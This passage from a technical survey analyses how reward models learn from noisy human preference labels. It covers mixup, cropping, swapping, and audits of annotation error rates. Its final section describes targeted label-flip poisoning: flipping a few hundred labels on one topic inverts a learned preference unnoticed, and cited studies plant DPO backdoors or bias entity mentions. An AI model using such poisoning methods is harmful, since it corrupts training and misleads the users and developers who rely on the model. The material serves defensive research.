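If the two outputs in each comparison are in random order, half of the labels are 1 and half are 0. Mixing a label of 1 with a random partner then gives an average target of λ + (1 − λ)/2. For the comparison with the larger weight, this is equivalent to a smoothing rate of 0.125 at α = 1 and 0.05 at α = 0.2. Unlike label smoothing, mixup also changes the inputs, so the softer target applies to a new pair between the originals.

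Mixup can flatten the learned reward even when the labels are clean. Suppose it gives equal weight to two comparisons with true gaps of 4 and 0. People choose the first output 98% of the time in the first comparison and 50% in the second, so the average target is 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05. A linear reward with the true gaps would give the mixed pair a gap of 2. It cannot fit both the original pairs and the mixed pair, so training settles on a compromise. The mismatch is much smaller for close pairs because the logistic function is nearly linear for small gaps. Mixing gaps of 1 and 0 gives a target gap of 0.47, while a linear reward gives 0.50. A flexible network could fit both the original and the mixed pairs by bending the reward between them, so the amount of flattening depends on the network.

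The effect of mixup depends on the order in which a dataset stores its outputs. Many datasets list the preferred output first, so every label is 1, every mixed label is also 1, and mixup does not soften the targets. It still weakens flipped labels, because the gap of a flipped comparison partly cancels the gap of the correct comparison it is mixed with.

The next table gives the fitted gaps with unlimited data for a linear reward. It assumes that every pair in the dataset has the same true gap and that all weights are equally likely:

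| Training | Clean labels, true gap of 2 | Clean labels, true gap of 4 | 20% flips, true gap of 2 | 20% flips, true gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| Mixup, random order | 1.91 | 3.14 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Mixup, preferred output first | 2.70 | 4.79 | 1.43 | 1.87 |

With random order, mixup flattens clean gaps and leaves already flattened ones almost unchanged. With the preferred output first, it stretches all the gaps, because it reduces the influence of genuine minority choices and flipped labels alike. If the weight were always one half, this version would exactly double every ordinary gap, as Dr. DPO does at β′ = 2. Neither version recovers the true gaps, and neither uses an estimate of the flip rate that would allow it to.

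The better argument for mixup is that it makes memorisation harder. Five hundred comparisons form 124,750 pairs, and each pair can be mixed with any weight, so the network rarely trains on the same mixture twice. A wrong label appears with a different partner each time. This benefit applies when data are limited, so it does not show up in the table.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that false preferences can spread through the augmented data. If 20% of labels are flipped, 36% of mixtures of two comparisons contain at least one wrong label. But the wrong labels still have only 20% of the total weight, so mixup spreads the errors more thinly without adding to them. This helps only if the network is less likely to fit many weak errors than fewer strong ones.

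### When an averaged clip no longer fits its label

Mixup assumes that the correct label for an average of two inputs is the average of their labels. *Denoising Mixup for Regression* (2026) points out that this assumption often fails, especially when the target is a number rather than a class, and that the mixed examples then have noisy labels.

This can easily happen with robot clips. In the walking task that Xie and colleagues use, part of the true reward is (cos φ + 1)/2, where φ is the angle at which the robot's torso leans. Suppose that in two comparisons the preferred clip leans forward by 20°, while the rejected clip leans forward by 60° in one and backward by 60° in the other. The preferred clips score 0.97 on this part of the reward and the rejected ones 0.75, so both labels are right. If mixup averages the two comparisons with equal weights, the averaged rejected clip is upright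 and scores 1.00, while the averaged preferred clip still scores 0.97. The mixed label is 1 because both original labels were 1, so it wrongly favours the clip with the lower score.

Collins, Bhatt and colleagues found in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* that the labels mixup gives to blended examples did not consistently match human perception, and suggested asking people to relabel them. A developer who can afford to do that for comparisons could instead spend the money on more judgements of real outputs, which would avoid the problem of impossible clips.

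### Why text needs a different approach

Text consists of discrete tokens, and there is no word halfway between "gold" and "silver". Averaging the embeddings of two answers token by token gives a sequence of numbers that no text would produce. The positions in the two answers don't correspond either, so the end of a short answer might be blended with the middle of a long one.

Averaging the two answers' final representations avoids the problem of alignment. Reward models usually compute the score as a linear function of this representation, so the mixed pair's gap is exactly the weighted average of the two original gaps. The results in the table then apply directly. However, the network still processes the same original texts on every pass, so this version probably protects less against memorisation than blending the inputs would.

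*MergeMix* extends mixup to models that take both images and text. It mixes the image inputs, while the language model generates ordinary text for the winning and losing responses. A ranking loss then trains the model on these pairs.

*LM-mixup* (2025) trains a language model to merge several incomplete or low-quality texts on a topic into a single, more informative one, instead of averaging them. The training set has about 144,000 examples based on Wikipedia, with 2 to 20 poor versions of each good text. This improves training material for language models, but it does not carry over directly to comparisons. If a model merges two mediocre answers into a good one, the average of their labels would not be a useful label for the new answer, so somebody would have to judge it again.

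### Tests of mixup against wrong labels

Hosseini and colleagues included MCP in their robot simulations with four experts. Each expert labelled different pairs, and MCP does not use the experts' identities. One expert who reversed every preference was therefore equivalent, for MCP, to uniform flips at a rate of 25%, and one who answered at random was equivalent to a rate of 12.5%.

Hosseini and colleagues report learning curves averaged over ten runs. On the task of sweeping an object into a hole, MCP did better than PEBBLE when one expert reversed every preference, but stayed well below their own method, TTP. When one expert instead answered at random, TTP and RIME did significantly better than both PEBBLE and MCP. On a running task with one expert answering at random, TTP did about as well as the other methods.

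The comparison between MCP and PEBBLE suggests mixup gives some protection when many labels are wrong, but RIME's filtering worked in both conditions on the sweeping task. The researchers measured only success rates and returns, so the test does not show whether the gaps were closer to the true ones.

Xie and colleagues criticise mixup but did not test it. Their method, hypothesis space batch cutting, keeps a set of possible reward functions and removes those that disagree with too many labels. It collects labels in batches of ten and assumes that at most a share γ of each batch is wrong. With γ = 0.2, a reward function has to agree with at least eight labels in every batch to survive. Their baseline used the ordinary logistic loss, as PEBBLE does:

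| Task and flip rate | Ordinary loss | Batch cutting | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, none | 444 | 459 | 473 |
| Walking, 20% | 402 | 447 | 473 |
| Walking, 30% | 277 | 417 | 473 |
| Balancing a pole, none | 143 | 138 | 149 |
| Balancing a pole, 20% | 52 | 131 | 149 |
| Balancing a pole, 30% | 43 | 111 | 149 |

Performance fell much less with batch cutting as the flip rate rose. In these tests, Xie and colleagues set γ to the true flip rate. In a separate walking test with a 20% flip rate, setting γ to 30% made little difference, but setting it to zero lowered performance sharply.

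The method is guaranteed to keep the true reward only if every batch stays within the limit. If each label had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches would contain more than two errors, and any one of those batches would rule out the true reward. The method is a serious alternative to mixup for learning good behaviour, but, like symmetric losses, it does not recover the sizes of the gaps.

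### Copying a label to altered examples

Many forms of augmentation make slightly changed copies of the outputs and keep the original label, on the assumption that the preference stays the same. For robots, a developer can cut a shorter section from each clip. For text, a language model can paraphrase both answers. This trains the reward model to keep its scores stable under small changes, but if the original label is wrong, the label on every copy is wrong too.

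If 20% of comparisons have flipped labels, making ten altered copies of each leaves the flip rate at 20%, but each error now appears in ten similar examples with the same wrong label. The network can then learn a single mistake as if it were well supported, and a filter that checks labels against similar examples can miss it. The copies don't count as ten votes, because a person judged the pair only once.

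Cropping can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Suppose clip A earns a reward of 2 in each of its last five steps and nothing in the first 45, while clip B earns 0.1 in each of its 50 steps. A has the higher total, 10 to 5. There are six ways to cut the same 45-step section from both clips, and B has the higher total in three of them, but all six keep the original label that A is better. Paraphrasing can also make a label wrong if the language model corrects the mistakes that made one answer worse, or lengthens an answer that people liked for being short.

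Under the Bradley-Terry model, cropping also changes the size of the learned reward. If a clip's advantage is spread evenly over its steps, cropping it from 50 steps to 45 reduces a true gap of 4 to 3.6. The label still comes from the full clips, where a gap of 4 means people choose the better one 98.2% of the time, so training raises the reward per step by 11% to compensate. This slight stretching is unrelated to the flattening caused by flipped labels.

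*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) copies labels on a larger scale. It trains robot controllers from comparisons of whole trajectories, and assumes that each step of the preferred trajectory is probably better than the corresponding step of the other. One judgement of two 100-step trajectories becomes 100 comparisons. The loss tolerates a set share of contradictions, which helps when some steps of a good trajectory are poor.

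Their noise test is easier than it may appear. They sorted trajectories into winners and losers, paired every winner with every loser, and then flipped some of the pairs. On a task where a robot arm avoids obstacles, 84% of its movements followed the preferred route with 30% of pairs flipped, compared with 88% without flips. Since each trajectory appeared in many pairs, most of its labels were still right. If a person had put a trajectory in the wrong group, all of its pairs would have been wrong.

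### SURF under random flips

SURF, Park and colleagues' extension of PEBBLE, combines cropping with pseudo-labels to learn from fewer human judgements. A pseudo-label is the reward model's prediction for a pair that nobody has judged. SURF adds it to the training data when the model is confident enough.

Cheng and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE when they tested RIME. Their table also includes two other extensions of PEBBLE that aim to save human effort. RUNE encourages the robot to explore where the reward model is uncertain, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well it helps the robot learn. These are averages over five flip rates of up to 30%, with ten runs at each. The first three tasks report returns and the others report success rates:

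| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button press | Sweep into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50.1% | 19.1% | 26.2% |
| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 42.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| RUNE | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27.0% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MRN | 537 | 539 | 140 | 43.5% | 14.7% | 6.4% |

SURF had a lower average than PEBBLE on all six tasks, and on Walker its return was less than a third of PEBBLE's. The differences on the button and sweeping tasks are small compared with the variation in the results. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to need less feedback rely too heavily on its quality. This fits the table, since RUNE and MRN, which don't use SURF's augmentation, also did worse than PEBBLE on every task.

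These results cannot show whether cropping or pseudo-labels caused the damage, because SURF always used both. Only separate runs with each alone could show that. Cropping repeats the wrong human labels. Pseudo-labels can create new errors, because a model trained on flipped labels may be confidently wrong about pairs that nobody judged, and it then trains on its own mistakes. Pseudo-labels also turn a prediction of, say, 99% into a certainty, which widens the gap.

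A semi-supervised method doesn't have to use every human label. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* presents Semi-DPO, a method for comparisons in which an image is better in some respects and worse in others. It treats pairs with consistent preferences as clean labelled data and pairs with conflicting preferences as unlabelled. The model therefore doesn't learn directly from the doubtful labels, but the result depends on the initial sorting being right.

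### Swapping the order of the answers

The simplest augmentation shows the two outputs in the opposite order and reverses the label. For a reward model that scores each output separately, the swapped copy is just a duplicate, because its loss is the same as the original's. If the label favours A over B, the loss after the swap is −log(1 − σ(r_B − r_A)), which equals the original −log σ(r_A − r_B).

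Swapping the order of the answers matters for a joint judge such as GRAM, which reads both together. Such a model can learn to favour a position, for example by adding a bonus b to the score of whichever answer comes first. If the better answer leads by Δ without the bonus, it leads by Δ + b when it comes first and Δ − b when it comes second. Training on both orders with the same preference minimises the average of the two losses, which is lowest at b = 0.

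If the position bias came from the annotators, training on swapped copies removes it but also shrinks the learned gap between the answers. Suppose the true gap is 2 and annotators give the first answer a bonus of 1. They choose the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. Training on swapped copies averages these rates to 84%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.67. If annotators saw the answers in random order, a developer could do better by training the joint judge on the original order only. The judge would then learn the bonus, and averaging its gaps of 3 and 1 over the two orders would recover the true gap of 2. Neither procedure corrects careless mistakes, because the swapped copy of a wrong label still favours the wrong answer.

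Kim and Kim, in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a different kind of swap to represent real disagreement between people. Personalised reward models give each annotator a short numerical profile, but with few labels per person, the model may ignore the profiles and learn a single reward for everyone. Kim and Kim create "swap annotators" with the opposite preferences and use their reversed labels to train the part of the model that produces the profiles. In their experiments, this made the model less prone to ignoring the profiles and improved its predictions of people's preferences. The reversed labels represent another possible taste, so the model learns from them instead of treating them as errors.

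### Building pairs that break a shortcut

If annotators tend to favour long answers, a developer can add pairs in which length does not predict which answer is preferred. More copies of the annotators' labels would only repeat the bias. RRM, a robust method of training reward models, pairs a response to the prompt with one written for a different prompt, and labels the relevant response as better. The irrelevant response may well be longer or more polished, so style alone does not predict the label. Crome uses a language model to write counterfactual versions of an answer that change one property and keep the others. Some versions are worse in substance, while others change only the style and are labelled as ties.

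In the earlier example of annotators who favour longer answers, the longer of two equally good answers won 60% of the time and got an undeserved lead of 0.41. Suppose the developer adds, for each such pair in the data, one pair that differs only in length and is labelled as a tie. If the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, the average share for the longer answer falls to 55% and its lead to 0.20. With three ties for each original pair, the lead falls to 0.10.

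Mismatched pairs may reduce length bias less than they seem to once the model has learned to recognise relevance. Suppose the relevant answer already scores 6 higher, and the longer answer is the relevant one half the time. The model then predicts nearly all of these labels correctly with or without a 0.41 bonus for length. The average gradient against the bonus is about 0.001 per pair, compared with 0.10 for a tie between answers that differ only in length. The model could therefore reject irrelevant answers and still prefer the longer of two relevant ones. Mismatched pairs should help most early in training, before the model can recognise relevance.

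A developer can also build the desired invariance into the training objective instead of teaching it through examples. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye et al., 2025) does this with PRISM, a method that learns features that stay the same under chosen changes to a response. PRISM consistently improved the reward model's accuracy on tasks unlike its training data, and policies trained on the reward relied less on shortcuts. These results are encouraging for reducing bias, but they don't show whether PRISM can handle randomly flipped labels.

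All of these methods require the developer to decide what people ought to care about. Labelling a short and a long answer as tied is correct if length was only a distraction, but wrong if readers wanted the extra detail. In the second case, the augmentation removes a real preference, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the annotators' labels because the method deliberately overrules them. Some prompts call for detail and others for brevity, so a rule that length never matters would be wrong for both.

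## Evidence from ordinary human annotation

In most tests so far, researchers flipped the labels themselves, so they knew how many were wrong. Nobody knows this number for ordinary human labels. Researchers can only estimate it by comparing the labels with something else, such as a second person's choice, an AI model's choice or a classifier's prediction, and counting the disagreements. These estimates range from 1% to 48% for widely used datasets, partly because the datasets differ and partly because researchers counted different things as noise.

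### Where the figure of 20% to 40% comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20% to 40% of labels are wrong, and they usually cite Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues, who count disagreement with a ground truth as noise, did not measure this figure. They collected ten results from other papers, only one of which describes human annotators. Five describe AI labellers, with noise rates from 15% to about 41%, and four describe reward models, with rates from 21% to 37%. Those nine results mostly record how often a model's choice differed from a human label, so they measure how well models predict people rather than how often people make mistakes.

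The human result, 19% to 37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The annotators were 58 "expert-level" labellers, mostly graduate students, though Gao and colleagues describe them as crowd workers. They compared six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. The study had no ground truth for these comparisons. It defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen people agree on a randomly chosen question. It calculated this with and without tie votes, which probably explains the wide range.

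As the earlier example of 70% agreement showed, a disagreement rate differs from a flip rate. For each of three disagreement rates, the next table gives the implied flip rate if both people are equally careless, and the implied reward gap if nobody makes mistakes and all pairs are equally close. The last two rates come from earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*.

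| Who disagreed | Disagreement | Flip rate if both are careless | True gap if neither is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two expert-level labellers (lower figure) | 19% | 11% | 2.1 |
| Two OpenAI labellers | 27% | 16% | 1.6 |
| An Anthropic researcher and a crowd worker | 37% | 25% | 1.1 |

If the Anthropic researchers were always right, the crowd workers' flip rate would be the full 37%. Disagreement also depends on which outputs people compare. When Wang and colleagues had annotators compare responses from their finished models, they agreed with one another 93% of the time.

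### What the 2026 audit counted

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, a program that searches for likely label errors. Cleanlab uses a classifier's predictions on examples the classifier wasn't trained on. It looks for labels where the classifier gives the opposite class at least as much probability as it gives that class, on average, across the examples labelled with it.

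| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The low figures come from ratings of single responses, not comparisons. Pan and colleagues reduce these ratings to "high" or "low" by splitting them near the middle. For UltraFeedback the rating is GPT-4's overall score from 1 to 10, and for PKU-SafeRLHF it is the severity of any harm from 0 to 3. A flagged rate of 6.09% therefore means that the classifier expected about one response in 16 to fall on the other side of the split. This procedure can't detect a wrong choice between two good answers, or a consistent bias. If GPT-4 always overrates long answers, for example, the classifier learns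 to expect that and doesn't flag those ratings.

The high figures may count correct comparisons as errors. The number of HH labels is about twice the number of comparisons in that dataset, which suggests that the audit treated each response separately as "chosen" or "rejected". A good answer that lost to a better one would then look like an error. If annotators made no mistakes and the two answers in each pair varied in quality independently, the best possible classifier that sees one answer at a time would still contradict 25% of the labels. Cleanlab would flag fewer because it requires more confidence before it flags a label, but 39% is not a reliable estimate of how many comparisons are wrong. For SHP, a collection of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, the audit flagged 48% of labels, while a reward model in Gao and colleagues' list disagreed with 26%.

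Pan and colleagues treat the three datasets with the lowest rates as nearly clean and flip some of their labels to test their own method, so those tests provide little evidence about natural errors.

### Labels that ten reward models reject

Wang and colleagues measured preference strength, the average gap in favour of the recorded label across ten reward models. It was negative for about 25% of HH's training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. HH therefore has at least four noise estimates: 37% from researchers, about 30% from AI labellers, 25% from reward models and 39% from Cleanlab.

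Wang and colleagues say only that pairs with negative preference strength "may have incorrect preference labels". Later papers less carefully cite this work for the claim that HH contains 25% to 30% noise. Honest choices between close answers could produce the same figure. If the true reward gap were 1.1 for every pair, a perfect reward model would contradict 25% of honest labels.

To test whether the suspect labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the weakest two groups did worse than chance on held-out human labels, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. Reversing the labels in the weakest two groups, a fifth of the data, improved the models trained on those groups.

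This is weaker evidence of labelling error than it seems, because accurate labels could give the same result. Suppose 80% of annotators want detailed answers, 20% want short ones, and all label accurately. The ten reward models learn to favour detail, so the labels favouring short answers have the lowest strength. A model trained only on those labels learns to favour short answers and does worse than chance on held-out labels, most of which favour detail. Reversing its training labels makes it predict the majority's preferences well.

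On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the 500 human labels with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Close choices alone do not easily explain the last figure. GPT-4 may simply reflect the majority's taste, but some of the labels look like mistakes. For example, one annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to advice on studying.

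Wang and colleagues tested the final reward models on the original human labels, on labels from GPT-4, and on the pairs where the two agreed. The methods that reversed or softened suspect labels did better overall and were more stable, but ordinary training scored higher on the original human labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the noise. The noise can't be random, because memorising random errors in the training data doesn't help a model predict different random errors in held-out data. Models trained the ordinary way must have learned something systematic about the annotators' choices that the corrections removed. It could have been a bias the annotators shared, or a human preference that GPT-4 lacks.

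### How suspect pairs behave during training

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (*Two Minds Better Than One*, 2025) classify pairs of answers by how their loss changes over several passes through the data. "Robust" pairs have a low average loss. "Non-robust" pairs have a high loss, and the model usually predicts the opposite of their label. "Ambiguous" pairs have a loss that varies widely between passes, and the model predicts their labels little better than chance. When the researchers inspected the ambiguous pairs manually, they found that people struggle to tell the two answers apart in some of them.

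They then trained a reward model on each type and used it to train a chatbot, with GPT-4 judging the responses. On helpfulness, the chatbot based on robust pairs won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, better than the one based on the full dataset (32.0% and 25.0%). Ambiguous pairs did worse (25.3% and 47.4%) than non-robust pairs (20.3% and 30.0%), although one would expect non-robust pairs to do the most damage if their labels were mostly reversed. On harmlessness, the chatbot based on non-robust pairs won 34.0% and lost 20.0%, so many of those labels must have been useful.

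Their method, collaborative reward modelling, trains two reward models at once. Each picks the low-loss pairs in a batch for the other to learn from, so that a model does not keep confirming its own mistakes. Both see the pairs in order of difficulty, starting with those that have the largest reward gap. With no added flips, the method discards 20% of the pairs in each batch. These are the accuracies on RewardBench after training on HH:

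| Training method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model, easy pairs first, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model, filtering by its own loss | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models filtering for each other, no ordering | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Full method | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 11.1-point gain without added flips comes from unreliable labels already in the data, but 7.2 points of it remain when one model trains on every label and only the order changes. This lead stays almost constant as the flip rate rises, while the extra gain from filtering falls from 3.9 points to 2.9, even though there are many more errors to filter out. RewardBench also seems insensitive to flips, since reversing 40% of the labels lowered the ordinary model's score by only two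 points. A large gain on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed errors.

### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME, their method for filtering and reversing suspect labels, with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students judged clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and knew only that it was supposed to learn backflips. Each training run used 100 labels, collected ten at a time. Every student labelled clips for both RIME and PEBBLE, an algorithm with no defence against noisy labels, in shuffled order and without knowing which was which. Hopper performed much better with RIME than with PEBBLE, and learned to do consecutive backflips with RIME.

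The students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts nearly 40% of the time. Cheng and colleagues call this an error rate, but some of the disagreement probably comes from different ideas of a good backflip and from close choices. Early in training, for example, a student may have to choose between two clips of a robot falling over.

The training's success is evidence against uniform flips. At a flip rate of 40%, 100 labels contain about as much information as four clean ones, which would hardly be enough to teach a backflip. In simulations with random flips at that rate, RIME failed on a running task even with 10,000 labels. The students must have either been much more reliable on the pairs that mattered for learning or judged consistently by a somewhat different standard.

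It is also unclear how much of RIME's advantage came from handling errors. Part of it could have come from RIME's warm start, which mattered a great deal on the simulated walking task. A third group of runs, using PEBBLE with the warm start, would have separated the warm start's effect from the filter's.

### Mislabelling and uncertainty

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) compares two kinds of noise mathematically. In a mislabelled dataset, every label has the same chance of being flipped. In an uncertain dataset, the annotator prefers the first output with probability σ(Δ/ω), where a larger ω makes the choice closer to random. Im and Li prove nearly identical guarantees for both. If there are enough examples and they are well separated in the model's internal representation, the share of pairs the model ranks wrongly stays close to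 zero until the noise rate approaches one half.

The equivalence depends on measuring only order. Uncertainty divides every gap by the same number. With ω = 2, for example, ordinary training fits true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 as 0.5, 1 and 2, and multiplying them all by 2 restores the true values. Flips flatten the gaps in a way that no single rescaling can undo. A developer therefore has to know which kind of noise is present if the sizes of the gaps matter, but may not need to know if only the order does.

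Im and Li also show that the noise rate alone doesn't determine the harm. They fine-tuned Llama models on statements that express a particular attitude, such as a "desire to remove safety precautions", and added noise of both kinds. As noise increased, accuracy held up longer when the model represented an attitude's positive and negative examples very differently. For poorly separated data, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². They suggest measuring the separation before training and using a robust method if it is low. They chose these statements because the original labels were cleaner than HH's, so the experiments test the theory but don't show what natural errors look like.

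### What a gain without added flips shows

When a robust method beats ordinary training on unaltered human labels, the improvement may come from removing errors, from ordinary regularisation, or from moving the system towards the preferences of the AI model that judges the results.

The most direct way to check whether a method removes errors is to have careful annotators judge a random sample of the pairs whose labels it discarded or reversed, mixed with pairs it left alone. The annotators would not see the original labels. If the method works, they should mostly disagree with the original labels on the first group and agree with them on the second. The original annotators should take part if possible, because people tend to correct a slip but repeat a real preference. GPT-4's relabelling in the preference-strength study comes closest to this check, but it can't show what the annotators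 meant.

An easier check is to flip some labels deliberately and see whether the method's lead grows. With added flips, collaborative reward modelling's lead on RewardBench shrank slightly, from 11.1 to 9.9 points. This counts against error removal as the main explanation for the lead, but it isn't conclusive, because errors also become harder to find as they become more common.

The size of a gain also helps identify its cause. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, as long as the noise rate was below 30%. If only about 6% of UltraFeedback's labels are wrong, removing all of them should add a few points at most. The URM and UDPO losses gained 4 to 10 points on UltraFeedback without added label flips, which suggests another cause. However, the models and judges differ between the studies, and the 6%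 estimate is uncertain.

To test for regularisation, researchers should tune the ordinary method as thoroughly as the robust one, including its β, weight decay and stopping time. They could also train the robust method on labels that careful people have already verified, since any remaining gain can't come from removing errors. For methods that discard or down-weight pairs, they can run a placebo test by shuffling the weights among the pairs at random and measuring how much of the gain survives. Regularisation does not always help. Gao and colleagues found that a larger β generally failed to reduce the harm from noise in DPO, and that more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results significantly worse. So a robust method may be a better regulariser than the usual ones, but that would not show that it recovers preferences from wrong labels.

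In the preference-strength study, the corrected reward models did better on GPT-4's labels and worse on the annotators' own, so the ranking of the methods depended on whose labels were used. If GPT-4 also judges the trained chatbots, a shift towards its preferences could be mistaken for a recovery of human ones. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with their human evaluators 91% of the time, which supports using it in place of those evaluators but not necessarily in place of the people who labelled HH.

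Collaborative reward modelling does better on this check, raising accuracy on held-out HH labels from 68.1% to 72.4% with no added label flips. Because people provided those labels, an AI judge's preferences cannot explain the gain, though regularisation still could. The corresponding check for the trained chatbots is to have people from the original annotator pool compare the responses, alongside AI judges from several developers.

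### When 35% of people prefer the other answer

Suppose 65% of people prefer a detailed answer, 35% prefer a short one, and nobody makes a mistake. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training gives a reward gap of 0.62 between the two answers, which preserves the split. A method that treats the minority's labels as errors and reverses them makes the vote unanimous, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

A flip-rate correction has a milder version of this effect, and its strength depends on which noise estimate the developer believes. The table assumes that the original model is equally likely to give either answer and that β is 0.5:

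| Assumed flip rate | Implied share for the detailed answer | Reward gap | How often the trained system gives the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.62 | 22% |
| 6% (audit of UltraFeedback) | 67% | 0.71 | 19% |
| 20% (low end of the usual range) | 75% | 1.10 | 10% |
| 30% | 88% | 1.95 | 2% |
| 39% (audit of HH) | Over 100% | No finite value | Almost never |

A developer who takes 20% to 40% as the rate of careless mistakes may therefore remove most or all of a real minority's influence.

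There are still good arguments for a majority target. Wang and colleagues assume that human choices are "a noisy representation of underlying truths", and for some pairs this is clearly right. If 35% of annotators prefer an answer with a wrong medical dose, the reward model should still score the other answer much higher. The same applies to safety, since a developer does not want a system to give a harmful answer 22% of the time just because that rate matches the strength of the preference.

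A majority target can also satisfy more people when the question is purely a matter of taste. If the system always gives the detailed answer, 65% of users get what they prefer, compared with 58% if it gives the short answer 22% of the time without knowing who is asking. Preserving the split also brings no benefit in best-of-n selection, which depends only on how the answers are ranked.

These replies are convincing for a single choice that matters equally to everyone. If the people who want short answers care more than about 1.9 times as much as the others, the short answer is better on average. The gap also affects trade-offs with other qualities. A moderate improvement in accuracy can outweigh a gap of 0.62 in favour of detail, but a gap of 4 may outweigh that improvement, in which case the system would choose a longer, less accurate answer. And if the same people are in the minority on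 every prompt, a majority target gives them the worse answer every time. Ordinary training doesn't solve this last problem, because a single score cannot record who wanted what. But it leaves the disagreement visible in the gap, so a developer can notice it and ask users which kind of answer they want.

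## Evidence from deliberately flipped labels

Suppose an attacker can read all N comparisons and reverse at most K labels, chosen for their effect, but can't add comparisons or edit the outputs. The attacker may want to do general damage or to change the trained system's behaviour in a particular way. The developer may know an upper limit on K, but doesn't know which labels were reversed and has no clean copy of the data. Most of the earlier remedies give little protection against this attack, and backward correction can make the damage several times worse.

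### Why a low average flip rate is not reassuring

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons compare a detailed answer with a short one on medical questions, and 600 of those labels favour the detailed answer. If an attacker reverses 200 of the 600, the split becomes 400 to 600 and the fitted gap goes from 0.41 to −0.41. The attacker has flipped only 0.2% of the labels in the whole dataset. Random flips at that rate would have lowered the share favouring the detailed answer from 60% to 59.96%.

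Ordinary checks would probably miss this attack. If held-out comparisons have the same mix of topics, accuracy on clean labels falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Correcting for the true average flip rate of 0.2% still leaves the gap at −0.41. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which someone reverses some or all of the labels on one topic and the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic.

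Published attacks have needed few false labels. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, cites two examples. Wu, Wang and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels, and Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues used 0.5% poisoned data to plant a harmful backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off) through DPO. In a dataset the size of HH, these shares would be about 480 and 800 comparisons. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added false comparisons instead of flipping labels, to make a language model mention a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably. The poisoned reward models still did about as well as clean ones on ordinary comparisons.

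Changing a system's overall behaviour seems to take far more poisoned comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who add comparisons to steer the system towards a chosen policy. The number they need grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This is consistent with the small budgets above, because a backdoor or an opinion about one entity affects only a small part of what the system does.

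### What one flip does to training

Whether a defence helps depends on how it changes the effect of a false label. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a simple result about this for DPO with a log-linear policy. Such a policy describes each output by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and training learns one weight per feature. Let v be the features of the preferred output minus those of the other. Flipping the label always shifts the pair's gradient by

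β · v,

whatever the current weights are. The same authors restate the result in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) and build a defence on it.

For a pair with implicit reward gap Δ, the slope of the logistic loss is −σ(−Δ) if the label favours the first output and σ(Δ) if it favours the second. The difference between these slopes is σ(Δ) + σ(−Δ), which is always 1. The gap changes with the weights at the rate βv. A linear reward model has a similar identity.

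The same calculation works for the other losses. Write y = 1 for a label that favours the first output and y = 0 for one that favours the second. The slope of the ordinary loss is then

σ(Δ) − ½ − (y − ½).

Label smoothing multiplies the last term by 1 − 2s, and backward correction divides it by 1 − 2ε. The next table gives the size of the shift from one flip, as a multiple of βv, with s and ε both set to 0.2:

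| Loss | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 either way | Gap of 4 either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Backward correction | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Forward correction | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

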